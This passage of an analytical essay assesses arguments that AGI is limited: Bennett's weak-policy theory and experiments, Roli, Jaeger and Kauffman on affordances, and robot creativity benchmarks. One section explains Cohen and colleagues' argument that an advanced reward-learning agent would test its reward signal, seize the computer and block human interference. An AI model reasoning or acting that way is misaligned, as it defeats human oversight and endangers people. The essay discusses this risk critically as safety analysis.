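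The formula is wrong because it counts a policy as successful whenever the policy permits all the new correct outputs, even if it also permits wrong ones. For example, one of the sets it counts in favour of the policy {*b*} contains only the unseen statement {*b*}. This statement can be an output only if the inputs include {*b*} or { }, and in either case {*b*, *c*} is also a possible output. The policy permits {*b*, *c*}, which is wrong on this task, but the formula still counts the policy as successful.

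The formula would be valid if a policy only had to permit every correct output in new situations. But then "never dim" would count as correct even when the lamp must always be off. A weaker policy permits more outputs, which could only help it, so the theorem would be true almost by definition.

Bennett also argues that choosing the weakest policy is necessary, because a policy cannot be correct if its extension is smaller than the set of correct outputs. This is true and is a good reason to avoid very strong policies. It does not show that the weakest policy is best, because a policy with a large enough extension can still permit wrong outputs. In the lamp task that requires "always off", {*b*} is wrong even though it has weakness 3 and there is only one correct output.

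The paper then uses an example with 11 programs to show that the shortest policy may not be the weakest. It compares {*z*}, which contains one program and has weakness 2, with {*j*, *k*}, which contains two and has weakness 4. However, {*j*} is also correct by the same rules, and with one program and weakness 5, it is both one of the shortest policies and the weakest. The example shows that choosing a shortest policy does not guarantee choosing the weakest, but it does not show that the two aims conflict.

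### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett also compared weak policies with short ones in experiments with binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which is enough to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 3. The environment had 256 states, one for each possible string, and policies could combine facts about the bits using "and", "or" and "not".

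Each operation had 16 correct strings. The program deleted the same bit from each string, and a policy had to restore it. In each trial the program took a random sample of the correct strings and found the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. It then used each policy to complete all 16 strings. A policy generalised only if it produced exactly the 16 correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

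| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest policy generalised | Shortest policy generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest policy did better than the shortest in every row. The difference was substantial with 10 or 14 examples, but there was almost none with six examples of addition. Bennett reports that weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of short ones. The factor of five comes from multiplication with six examples, where the shortest policy succeeded in about 1% of trials, which is no more than three trials. According to Bennett's thesis, weak policies have a greater advantage when there are fewer examples, but for addition the advantage grew from 1.1 times with six examples to 2.8 times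 with 14.

The paper also reports the share of the 16 correct strings that each policy produced when it did not fully generalise. With six examples of addition, the average was 75% for the weakest policy and 48% for the shortest. This measure does not penalise wrong strings, so it favours permissive policies, and a policy that permitted everything would score 100%.

These results are evidence that weak policies can be useful for small arithmetic problems. They cannot establish that the weakest policy is best in general, because addition and multiplication have regularities that most tasks in such a vocabulary lack. The results are therefore compatible with a tie over all possible tasks.

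Bennett finds further support in the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that looks for rules behind sequences and often generalises well. It uses only rules that apply to everything of a certain kind. Its designers credited its success to a strong inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, which they took from Kant's philosophy. Bennett thinks it generalises well because such general rules are weak and because the designers chose a vocabulary suited to the sequences. The work on the engine did not test this explanation against others, and he notes that the engine can only handle sequences that its language can describe.

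### What the 2025 thesis changes

In his thesis, Bennett credits Nora Belrose with noticing that the 2023 proof miscounted tasks. He calls this "a significant error" and says he has corrected it. The new proof has the same formula and conclusion but introduces "policy tasks". The policy task of a policy is the largest task whose correct outputs are the policy's entire extension.

The new proof assumes that the unknown parent is either one of these policy tasks or a child of one. Its next claim is that a policy correct on a task must also be correct on that task's children, so a learner should choose the policy whose policy task has the most children. This is supposed to be the weakest policy.

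The lamp is a counterexample to this argument. Suppose a task has the inputs {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*}, and the correct outputs {*b*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. The policy {*b*} is correct on this task but wrong on one of its children, the "always off" task, which has the inputs {*a*} and {*b*} and the single correct output {*a*, *b*}. "Always off" is a child because Bennett's definition lets a child have fewer correct outputs as well as fewer inputs.

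The thesis also treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if their inputs differ. This would make the original lamp task equivalent to the "always off" task, although {*b*} is correct on the original and wrong on the other. Counting sets of correct outputs instead of tasks does favour the weaker policy. Across all the larger sets of inputs, {*b*} is correct for three different sets of outputs and {*a*, *b*} for only one. (The formula gives four and one.) But this count ignores the inputs, which help determine whether a policy is correct.

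Bennett defends the uniform distribution by arguing that any other choice would be an unnecessary assumption. A uniform distribution is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the tasks ahead, but it still requires deciding what counts as a separate task. In the lamp example, that decision determines whether the two policies tie.

The thesis also changes the definition of an uninstantiated task, which makes the comparison between bodies fairer. The original definition allowed an uninstantiated task to return any child of the overall task, so one vocabulary might get a much easier task than another. In the thesis, it returns a child at the highest level available in the given vocabulary.

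Bennett also tries to explain why simple rules often work well if simplicity is not what makes them generalise. He argues that when the vocabulary is P, each policy can be expressed as a single program, so all policies are equally simple. Real bodies have finite vocabularies and cannot have a separate program for every policy. A body that can express weak policies briefly can fit more of them into its vocabulary, and he thinks natural selection favours such bodies. Simple rules would then tend to be weak ones.

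This explanation is plausible, but the proof about P assumes that statements with the same meaning have the same extension. The lamp statements {*d*} and {*a*, *b*} have the same meaning but different extensions. Replacing a policy with a single program that is true in the same states can therefore change its weakness. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), the summary that accompanied the thesis, presents the whole theory as one of optimal learning, supported by proofs and experiments.

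Bennett restates the upper bound as Theorem 4 of the thesis, with essentially the same proof, which still depends on the theorem about weak policies. He adds that choosing weak policies will not always be enough, because a system's vocabulary may be unable to express a good one. He therefore advises building systems whose vocabularies can express the weakest correct policies for the tasks they will face.

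## Whether Bennett's bound makes general AI more limited or safer

Bennett concludes from his upper bound that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. He argues for this only briefly in his paper on computational dualism, but the rest of his theory helps complete the argument.

The bound arguably makes general AI more limited, because a system can use only the distinctions its body can realise, and any body that people can build has a finite vocabulary. The best vocabulary contains every program, so every real system falls short of it. A larger vocabulary also makes learning harder, because *n* programs give up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 programs. A designer therefore has to leave most distinctions out, and the system cannot learn a policy that depends on a missing one.

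The argument that the bound makes general AI safer is that much research on AI risk is based on idealised software agents such as AIXI. If an agent's success also depends on its hardware and surroundings, predictions based on the software alone may be wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Bennett's upper bound. In his thesis, Bennett answers a published criticism by Chris Fields and colleagues, but that criticism is about whether his theory locates the control of attention at a boundary. Objections to the bound therefore have to be worked out from its definitions.

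### Where the bound places people and machines

The bound describes a best vocabulary and a best policy, but it doesn't quantify how well any machine could perform or show how close a person comes to it. A machine could be far below the bound and still outperform every person. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that someone who thinks AGI is possible but superintelligence is not must assume that machines can reach roughly human ability but not exceed it. That assumption becomes harder to defend as machines overtake people in more fields, and nothing in Bennett's definitions supports it.

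People also have finite vocabularies. The Bekenstein bound, which Bennett uses to argue that vocabularies are finite, says that the most information a sphere can hold is proportional to its radius times its mass. A sphere about the size and mass of a human brain (7 centimetres in radius and 1.4 kilograms) can hold at most about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. The limit for a one-tonne machine with a radius of one metre is about 10,000 times higher. Neither the brain nor the machine comes near its limit, but if the limit did matter, the machine would have the advantage.

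Machines can also change their vocabularies. A robot that cannot tell a hot pan from a cold one will be able to once someone fits a heat sensor. Genewein and colleagues expect that advanced AI could extend its body much as people do with vehicles and instruments, and could control anything from a single robot to a swarm spread over large distances. Bennett's enactivism supports counting such equipment as part of the system, since it treats a person's pen and paper as part of the thinking. A system that can acquire new parts is therefore not bound by the limits of one body.

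Searching a large vocabulary exhaustively is impossible, but a learner can find a good policy without finding the best one. In his 2025 survey, Bennett gives the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 175 billion possible settings. Training tries only a tiny fraction of them, adjusting the numbers gradually to reduce the model's errors. The trained model is unlikely to be optimal, but it can write essays and code.

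### Making up for slow learning

The bound is mainly about sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs before it does well on new cases. A machine can make up for poor sample efficiency with speed. If it needs 100 times as many examples as a person to learn a skill but can practise 10,000 times as fast, it will learn the skill in a hundredth of the time. Bennett himself thinks a learning system can reach any level of skill if it has enough resources. He would call the machine less intelligent because it used more resources, but it could still do the job better.

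Digital systems have other ways to compensate. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can read several books in seconds, and that a copy of an AI system can start with everything the original has learned. A thousand identical copies could each have different experiences and directly share the changes that training made to their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain what they have learned. Available computing power is also growing roughly tenfold each year, because cheaper hardware multiplies it by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. At that rate, a method that needs 100 times more computing power than is available today will be feasible in two years.

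Speed helps less when examples are scarce. A computer can play many games of chess overnight, but it cannot finish a ten-year drug trial in a week. Bennett thinks that problems with little data far outnumber those with plenty, and he wrote in 2025 that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will".

For AI in general, "always" is already hard to defend. Genewein and colleagues list several new results from AI systems, including faster methods for multiplying tables of numbers and a proof that, with an added force, a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. These results took a great deal of computing, which fits Bennett's remark that scale will eventually work, but "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He could also reply that newer systems do not rely on scale alone, since he already described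 OpenAI's o3 model as a hybrid.

### If every task were equally likely

To avoid unnecessary assumptions, Bennett treats every task as equally likely, but it is hard to see how experience could help anyone in such a world.

Bennett's arithmetic experiments had 16 possible inputs with 16 possible answers each, which allows 16¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, possible answer tables, including those for addition and multiplication. If all the tables are equally likely and a learner has seen the answers to 15 inputs, 16 tables still fit, one for each possible answer to the last input. The learner's chance of getting that answer right is 1 in 16, the same as before it had seen any answers.

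The world people act in is more regular than this. Someone who has seen many dropped cups fall can safely expect the next one to fall too. Bennett's own account of life depends on such regularity. In his thesis, he argues that a slime mould can be more adaptable than a rock, despite being more fragile, because the slime mould lives in a very stable environment.

In the thesis, the "no free lunch" theorems also raise the question of why a preference for simple models works. The same question applies to a preference for weak policies. If some tasks are more likely than others, the best policy depends on which ones they are. In the lamp example, most people who want the lamp off whenever it isn't bright might be trying to save electricity. A learner that chose "always off" would then succeed more often than one that followed Bennett's rule and chose "never dim". Similarly, an agent whose inductive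 bias suits the real world could do better there than the agent at Bennett's upper bound.

### Why Bennett expects living things to adapt better

In later work, Bennett makes another argument for limits on computers, and this one does distinguish them from people. Bennett and colleagues observe that living things adapt at every level, whereas AI on an ordinary computer adapts only in its software. In his thesis, Bennett proposes a "Law of the Stack", which holds that adaptability at higher levels depends on adaptability at lower ones. He compares current AI to an inflexible bureaucracy that can only adapt from the top down. A soft robot made of self-organising material could adapt and repair itself at lower levels, and he thinks it might be as generally intelligent as a human.

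This is a reasonable argument about efficiency. In his survey, Bennett compares adaptation at lower levels to writing a program in C instead of Python, a language further removed from the hardware. The C program may run faster and use less energy, but a Python program can compute the same answers. The difference matters most for a machine that must react quickly, run on little power or survive damage without help. It matters less for a computer in a data centre, where technicians can replace broken parts.

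It can also restore a backup on another machine. Bennett objects that copying software does not preserve the original but "births a new instance as mortal as the last". That may matter to someone who hopes to live for ever as software, but it does not reduce capability, because on standard hardware the new instance has the same skills.

Genewein and colleagues describe a different possible weakness, an idea they credit to Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information much more slowly than their brains process it, which forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine that exchanges data much faster may not need such abstractions, and so may never form them. Training on human data seems to help, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether it is enough.

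In a 2025 survey, Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which is a demanding standard. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and some more. If a machine can prove theorems that a chemist cannot, but cannot handle glassware as the chemist can, neither is more adaptable than the other. A machine could therefore surpass people at nearly all intellectual work without counting as more adaptable than a human scientist.

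The introduction to Bennett's thesis describes the proofs and experiments on efficient adaptation as useful for building superintelligence, and he does not present his results as a barrier to it.

### The argument that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward

One of the risk arguments that Bennett's dualism paper cites is about agents that have to learn their goal from a signal such as a reward. It comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022).

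For example, suppose someone rates an agent's work by typing a number into a computer, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the theory that the reward depends on the quality of the work and the theory that it depends on the number in the computer, however that number gets there. More ratings will not help the agent tell which theory is right as long as better work gets higher numbers.

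The agent could change a number without changing the work to find out which one its reward follows. If the reward followed the number, the agent would have a reason to take control of the computer. It would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, so that the rewards kept coming for as long as possible. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

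Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay about existential risk, defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion. A system's body or surroundings could affect most of them:

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How its body or surroundings could matter |
|---|---|
| 1. It thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | A small vocabulary might not express them |
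| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | No obvious effect beyond the system's general ability |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward depends on the physical signal | Its vocabulary might not express that theory |
| 4. It can test the two theories at little cost | Physical barriers could make a test expensive |
| 5. If its choice of actions is rich enough, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | A sealed room could restrict its actions |
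| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent in a game if winning is possible | Slow or fragile hardware could be a handicap |

The assumptions describe what a whole system can do, so they could apply to a data centre, a robot or an animal. None of them requires software to be separable from hardware. The argument also depends on the reward being a physical signal that the agent can reach, which fits Bennett's view that an agent is part of its environment.

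Other AI risk researchers had rejected the separation of agent and world before Bennett's paper. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts the loop of actions, observations and rewards that AIXI assumes with an agent inside the world it is trying to understand. Earlier still, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI whose code is part of the environment. The environment can read and rewrite the code, and the agents can alter their own inputs. In his thesis, Bennett praises Ring and Orseau's later attempt to formalise an alternative to dualism, but says it does not go far enough.

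### Whether a general system would meet the assumptions

A narrow vocabulary could make an agent safer. Cohen gives the example of an agent that has only encountered chess. The theory that winning brings reward is much simpler than the theory that reward comes from a memory cell in a computer somewhere on Earth. Such an agent would probably be strongly biased against the second theory, so the third assumption would fail. In Bennett's terms, its vocabulary could describe pieces and squares but not computers, which would make the agent safer but more limited.

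An AGI in Bennett's sense could not be so narrow. Human scientists can study computers and the people who use them, so a system that adapts at least as generally must be able to as well. Bennett adds that an artificial scientist must perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge with using it. These requirements are similar to Cohen's first two assumptions.

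Bennett's thesis also predicts that a system that chooses weak policies will learn to recognise whatever it needs to, provided its vocabulary is large enough. If it needs rewards, it should therefore learn to recognise what controls them. So if Bennett's theory is right, an AGI that depends on rewards is more likely than a narrow system to meet the assumptions.

An AI that met the first three assumptions could still be unable to take over the world. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to be an existential threat, except by helping to create more advanced AI. Bennett's bound would rule out the danger only if it capped AI's abilities below the level needed to overcome human resistance, and it gives no figure for that level.

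Cohen considers several ways the assumptions could fail. An agent that cares only about the near future has less to gain from experimenting. Developers could seal an agent in a room with its human operator until the end of each task, which might prevent it from interfering with its reward. He doubts that many developers would accept these restrictions without being forced to. He gives a deliberately optimistic estimate of 10% for the chance that every dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one assumption even if developers made no special effort to ensure this.

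A more direct objection is that an agent can learn from rewards without wanting them. Most people, for example, do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Cohen replies that people also have innate desires, so they are a poor guide to an agent that gets its goals only from rewards. He imagines an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and can play each one 50 times. To do well, it would have to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. This argument is convincing for an agent that must keep learning new goals from rewards, but less so for one that stops learning from rewards after training. Cohen agrees that it does not apply to an agent that has stopped learning, but he thinks few developers would give up the advantages of continual learning.

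### Weak policies, goals and cooperation

Bennett's preference for weak policies could create a safety problem. Safety often requires a system to avoid actions that none of its examples covered, but the weakest policy forbids no more than it has to. Someone who wanted to save electricity might show a system only that a lamp should be off when it isn't bright. The system would then choose "never dim", which still allows it to turn the lamp up to full brightness. This may be harmless with a lamp, but it would matter if the system controlled a chemical plant.

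In his thesis, Bennett also rejects the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. That idea implies that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. His proof again divides a situation into software, hardware and environment, and the environment determines whether the system achieves the goal. For every environment, he says, some hardware succeeds regardless of the software, because it always produces the right behaviour, and any software will fail on some hardware. Success therefore depends on the hardware. Because the behaviour of any given hardware achieves only some goals, he concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

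This shows that a body can suit some goals better than others, but it doesn't show that capable systems will have good goals. The first step applies to harmful goals too. If the goal is to empty other people's bank accounts and some behaviour would achieve it, there is hardware that produces that behaviour.

Bennett's account of cooperation is more reassuring, at least for systems of similar ability. He argues that when two agents interact repeatedly and can accurately predict each other's intentions, deception may no longer benefit them, because each can appear cooperative only by being cooperative. But a machine that understood people much better than they understood it could deceive them without being found out.

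Bennett calls safety "tangential" to his thesis, but he recommends adapting the institutions and other systems around an AI as well as the AI itself, and warns against too much control from the top. If the rules leave a group with no policy that all its members can follow, some members may break away and pursue their own goals, as cancer cells do in a body. Restricting a group of AI agents too tightly could therefore make the group less safe.

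## The argument that only organisms can find new uses for things

Bennett thinks a machine made of self-organising material could be as generally intelligent as a person. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, draw a firmer line between living things and computers. They conclude that no system that runs on algorithms can have general intelligence, even if it controls a robot. Their argument has four steps:

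1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. Every algorithm works within a predefined ontology, which is the stock of categories, properties and rules it starts with.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a truly new use for anything, with or without a robot body.

An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with particular goals and abilities. A step is an opportunity for someone who wants to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle for someone who wants to go in.

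### Engine blocks, bricks and coconuts

Roli and colleagues take their definition of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It includes reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals. They think these abilities depend on improvisation. For example, someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape, even though corks aren't made for mending ceilings.

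The argument's main example is an engine block, which helps to drive a car but can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack a coconut on one of its corners. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone who knows that the block makes a good one cannot infer from this that its corners will break a coconut. New uses also appear as the world changes. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, point out that nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265. They call the number of uses "indefinite" because nobody can say what it is or even whether it is infinite.

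Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but their shapes and connections determine every possible combination. Someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join bricks anywhere and cut them into any shape, so nobody can define the possible pieces in advance. Roli and colleagues think people, unlike algorithms, are in this position.

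They then consider a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could know that the hardness matters and the new position does not. If the solution takes several steps and the early ones bring no visible progress, the robot cannot tell that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, or because its programmers had already supplied the facts it needed.

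### Why the authors think only living things have goals

Living things are autopoietic, meaning they produce and maintain themselves. Roli and colleagues explain this through closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process but stays the same, at least while the process lasts. For example, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unaltered.

In a cell, the constraints help produce one another. Enzymes make the materials for the membrane, the membrane keeps the chemistry inside the cell stable, and new enzymes need that chemistry to fold into their working shapes. A candle flame also keeps itself burning for a while, but it does not make its own wax.

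A cell that stops this work dies. The authors think this gives it the goal of staying alive and makes some things good for it and others bad. They do not mean that the cell is conscious. A bacterium that swims towards food has a goal in their sense, whereas an algorithm has only targets its designers chose. They argue that something without goals of its own has no opportunities or obstacles, and so no affordances.

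Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sets out three contrasts between organisms and algorithms:

| | Organisms | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Self-manufacture | They build and maintain themselves, which gives them their own goals | Someone else provides their targets and the computer they run on |
| Embodiment | Code and body are inseparable: genes code for the enzymes that read genes | Engineers keep software separate from hardware |
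| World | They live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined | They exist in a "small world", where every problem is well-defined |

He expects that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the contrast between large and small worlds. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the features of its surroundings that matter, a process they call relevance realisation. To a paramecium, a single-celled swimmer, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but has to deal with the way water flows.

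They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process. A program that searches for the relevant features needs to know which features to search through, but choosing those requires another search for relevance, and so on without end. Rules of thumb do not solve the problem, because using one requires recognising which situations it suits. The features that matter in different situations also have nothing in common that could be used to define relevance.

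This is a philosophical argument, not a formal limit. A proof would need a formal definition of relevance, and the authors say nobody can give a complete one. They accept that a program can partly imitate relevance realisation, and claim only that the imitation will always leave something out.

### Finding uses without a list

Nobody can list all the new uses for things in advance, and Kauffman and Roli say explicitly that they are talking about what is impossible for humans. People still find new uses one at a time, so the inability to list them all does not show that a program cannot find any.

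The halting problem is an exact parallel. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, but an algorithm can run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and report each one that stops. It will eventually find every program that halts, although it will never have a complete list.

Kauffman and Roli also argue that set theory, and with it most of mathematics, does not apply to uses that have yet to emerge. One of their reasons is that two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and nobody can prove once and for all what the uses of a screwdriver are. However, this rule defines when two sets are identical without requiring that anyone can check. The set of halting programs is well defined even though no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to the set.

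The argument is right that one use of an object often does not imply another. But a program can start from an object's physical properties instead of a known use. For example, an engine block's weight, shape and hardness explain both why it holds down paper and why it breaks coconuts.

### Whether a new use is just a new combination

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick from three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. They say this would not count as discovering a new affordance, because the answer was already implicit in the program's ontology. But a person who thinks of the trick also knows that hard things break brittle ones. If the program has discovered nothing because it used this knowledge, then neither has the person.

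The Lego example depends on how finely a program describes the world. A program that only represents whole bricks cannot represent a cut one, but a program that represents plastic as a grid of cells can. A brick measuring 32 by 16 by 10 millimetres contains 5,120 cells of one cubic millimetre. Keeping or removing each cell gives 2⁵¹²⁰ possible shapes, or about 10¹⁵⁴¹. Nobody could list them all, but the program can describe any one of them, including shapes nobody has thought of, with 5,120 bits.

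Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection, that a detailed enough description of the universe would already contain every future use. They reply that nobody can work out from low-level physics which larger things will come to matter. Biologists can explain why hearts evolved, but nobody could have predicted them. This is good reason to doubt that anyone can predict the course of evolution. The robot's task is much easier, because it already has the goal of opening a coconut and can test an idea by trying it.

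Even a program that could describe every possibility could not try them all, because there are far too many. Kauffman and Roli note that there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins made of 200 amino acids. If every particle in the universe had made one at each tick of the shortest physical timescale since the Big Bang, they would have made only about 10¹⁴⁰. (They say that making them all would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, but their own figures give 10¹²⁰.) A program therefore needs a way to focus on promising possibilities, which brings back the problem of relevance.

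If the endless regress stopped every system, it would stop organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain that bacteria came to swim towards food through trial and error over many generations. Nobody had to define relevance for them, because bacteria with worse habits left fewer descendants. Training a neural network also favours whatever works, without anyone specifying which features matter. Jaeger and colleagues object that people still choose the network's data and target, which is true but does not show that the network cannot learn what matters for that target.

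### Memory, insight and borrowed goals

Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own internal history. But a trained network also has a history. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a chatbot's replies also depend on the earlier part of the conversation. Two networks with the same design but different training can answer the same question differently.

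The authors could reply that training data are inputs too, but by that standard so are the food and experiences that shaped an animal. Unlike a network, an animal builds and repairs the body that stores its history. That difference may matter to whether a network is alive, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the network can think of a new use for an engine block.

They also anticipate the objection that AI often surprises people. They answer that a chess program derives even a surprising move from the rules, and that people are surprised only because they cannot follow so many combinations. This reply is fair, since surprise alone proves little.

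However, they also say that mathematical discovery depends on insight, which they, like Penrose, consider non-algorithmic. AI systems have since proved new mathematical results, so either such discoveries do not require insight or insight can be algorithmic.

The argument about goals is stronger, but it mainly concerns the definition of general intelligence. A cook can improvise a way to open a coconut even when the goal of opening it came from a customer. Likewise, a machine could perform most cognitive tasks as well as a person while pursuing only goals that people gave it. Such a machine would be an AGI in the usual sense, but not by Roitblat's definition, which requires an AGI to set its own goals. Roli and colleagues themselves accept that AI may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities".

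They also accept that future machines could escape the limit, for example if engineers built them from living cells. They warn that people might not be able to control a machine that chose its own goals.

The objection they take most seriously is that nobody may be able to distinguish real agency from a good imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory is better than one that treats organisms as computers, because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This may be a good reason to prefer it as a theory of biology, but it doesn't show that an imitation would be less capable.

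### Tests of improvised use

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can find unusual uses for objects. The problem was much like the one with the coconut. Each robot could already do a task with one tool and had to choose a substitute from seven to nine other objects. One robot arm, for example, could pull a distant object closer with a toy hockey stick, and its possible substitutes included a walking cane, a selfie stick and a crowbar that was too heavy for it.

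The method has three stages:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model looks at the familiar tool and suggests features that might matter, such as its length or the angle of its tip.
2. A program creates altered versions of the tool, and the robot tries them in a simulation to find out which features affect success.
3. The robot looks for real objects whose features fall within the range that worked.

The researchers measured the share of suitable objects that each method identified, averaged over ten runs. They also tested a version that had complete 3D models of all the candidates and could try each one in simulation.

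| Task | Robot's method | GPT-5.2 alone | Complete 3D models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling an object closer | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Scooping sweets from a bowl | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Standing on something to reach a shelf | 67% | 0% | 100% |

This partly explains how a robot could know which properties matter. Simulated experiments can identify them, and the robot does not need a list of suitable objects. However, people set the goal and taught the robot the original skill, and GPT-5.2 learned from human writing which features might be worth testing. The model missed about 4% of the features that mattered. Asking it again often helped, but the robot could not discover a feature that the model never suggested. This fits the claim that a system cannot get beyond its ontology, although here a language model supplied the ontology and nobody had to write it out.

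Language models do less well at choosing an unusual tool from a description. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about 14,000 household problems. GPT-5.2 generated a database of 157,427 uses for the parts of everyday objects, and the researchers built each problem around one of these uses. The model being tested read descriptions of several objects and had to choose the right object and part, such as the tip of a key for cutting open a sealed box.

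On average, the models chose the right object in 51% of the problems, and both the right object and the right part in 19%. Random guessing would score about 14% and 2%. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got both right in 26% of the problems, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2. Rare uses were the hardest. In a smaller test where models had to ask for each object's description, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8%, and it took an average of only 2.6 turns before answering.

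GPT-5.2 did poorly on problems that it had helped to write. It could produce unusual uses when asked about a particular part, but it often failed to pick the intended part when given a problem. This supports the view that judging relevance is harder than generating possibilities. The scores may be too low, because each problem has only one accepted answer. The researchers tried to exclude problems with equally good alternatives, but they relied on a language model to identify them. The main results compare models with one another rather than with people, so they cannot show that organisms have an ability that machines lack.

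*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version with pictures, in which a model sees a scene and has to decide which objects and parts to inspect more closely. Even the best models solved fewer than 25% of the 333 problems. But training open models on examples of careful inspection, using a separate set of 868 problems, more than doubled the score in the best case. A weakness that shrinks so much with training is unlikely to be a fixed limit on algorithms.

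### How this differs from Bennett's enactivism

Bennett also draws on enactivism, but he describes organisms and machines in the same formal terms and treats everything they do as computation. A vocabulary in his theory resembles a predefined ontology, since a system cannot use distinctions outside it. But the theory gives every organism a finite vocabulary too, so this limit does not separate living things from machines.

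Jaeger and colleagues deny that cognition is computation. They point out that Turing's theory was a model of a person calculating by rote, and that a process such as a storm is not a computation just because a computer can simulate it. This distinction is reasonable, but it matters less for what machines can do, because a robot can act on a simulated choice of tool even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

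In *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*, Gahrn-Andersen (2023), another enactivist, welcomes the account's emphasis on affordances but criticises Kauffman and Roli for treating uses as meaningful information. He thinks this may conflict with the original theory of autopoiesis, whose founders denied that information plays any part in how organisms produce themselves.

Jaeger and colleagues also claim that no simulation of an organism can be complete. They rely on the biologist Robert Rosen, who used an abstract diagram to represent how living things are organised and argued that no single model could capture everything such a system might do. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have since modelled the diagram in a computer program, but reply that any given model will always miss some behaviour, much as any given set of axioms leaves some truths of arithmetic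 unprovable. However, they add that relevant truths of this kind are very rare in practice, and that people can always extend a model to include behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, an algorithm could miss some of what organisms do and still improvise in nearly every situation that people care about.

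## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Jaeger and colleagues claim that no simulation of an organism can be complete. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make a similar claim about many other things, including the climate and the stock market. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible. They updated the book in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against two common replies. Their argument has four steps:

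1. Computers can only run mathematical models.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. No computer can therefore match human intelligence.

Faster computers would not help, because they would still need a model to run.

### Complex systems and adequate models

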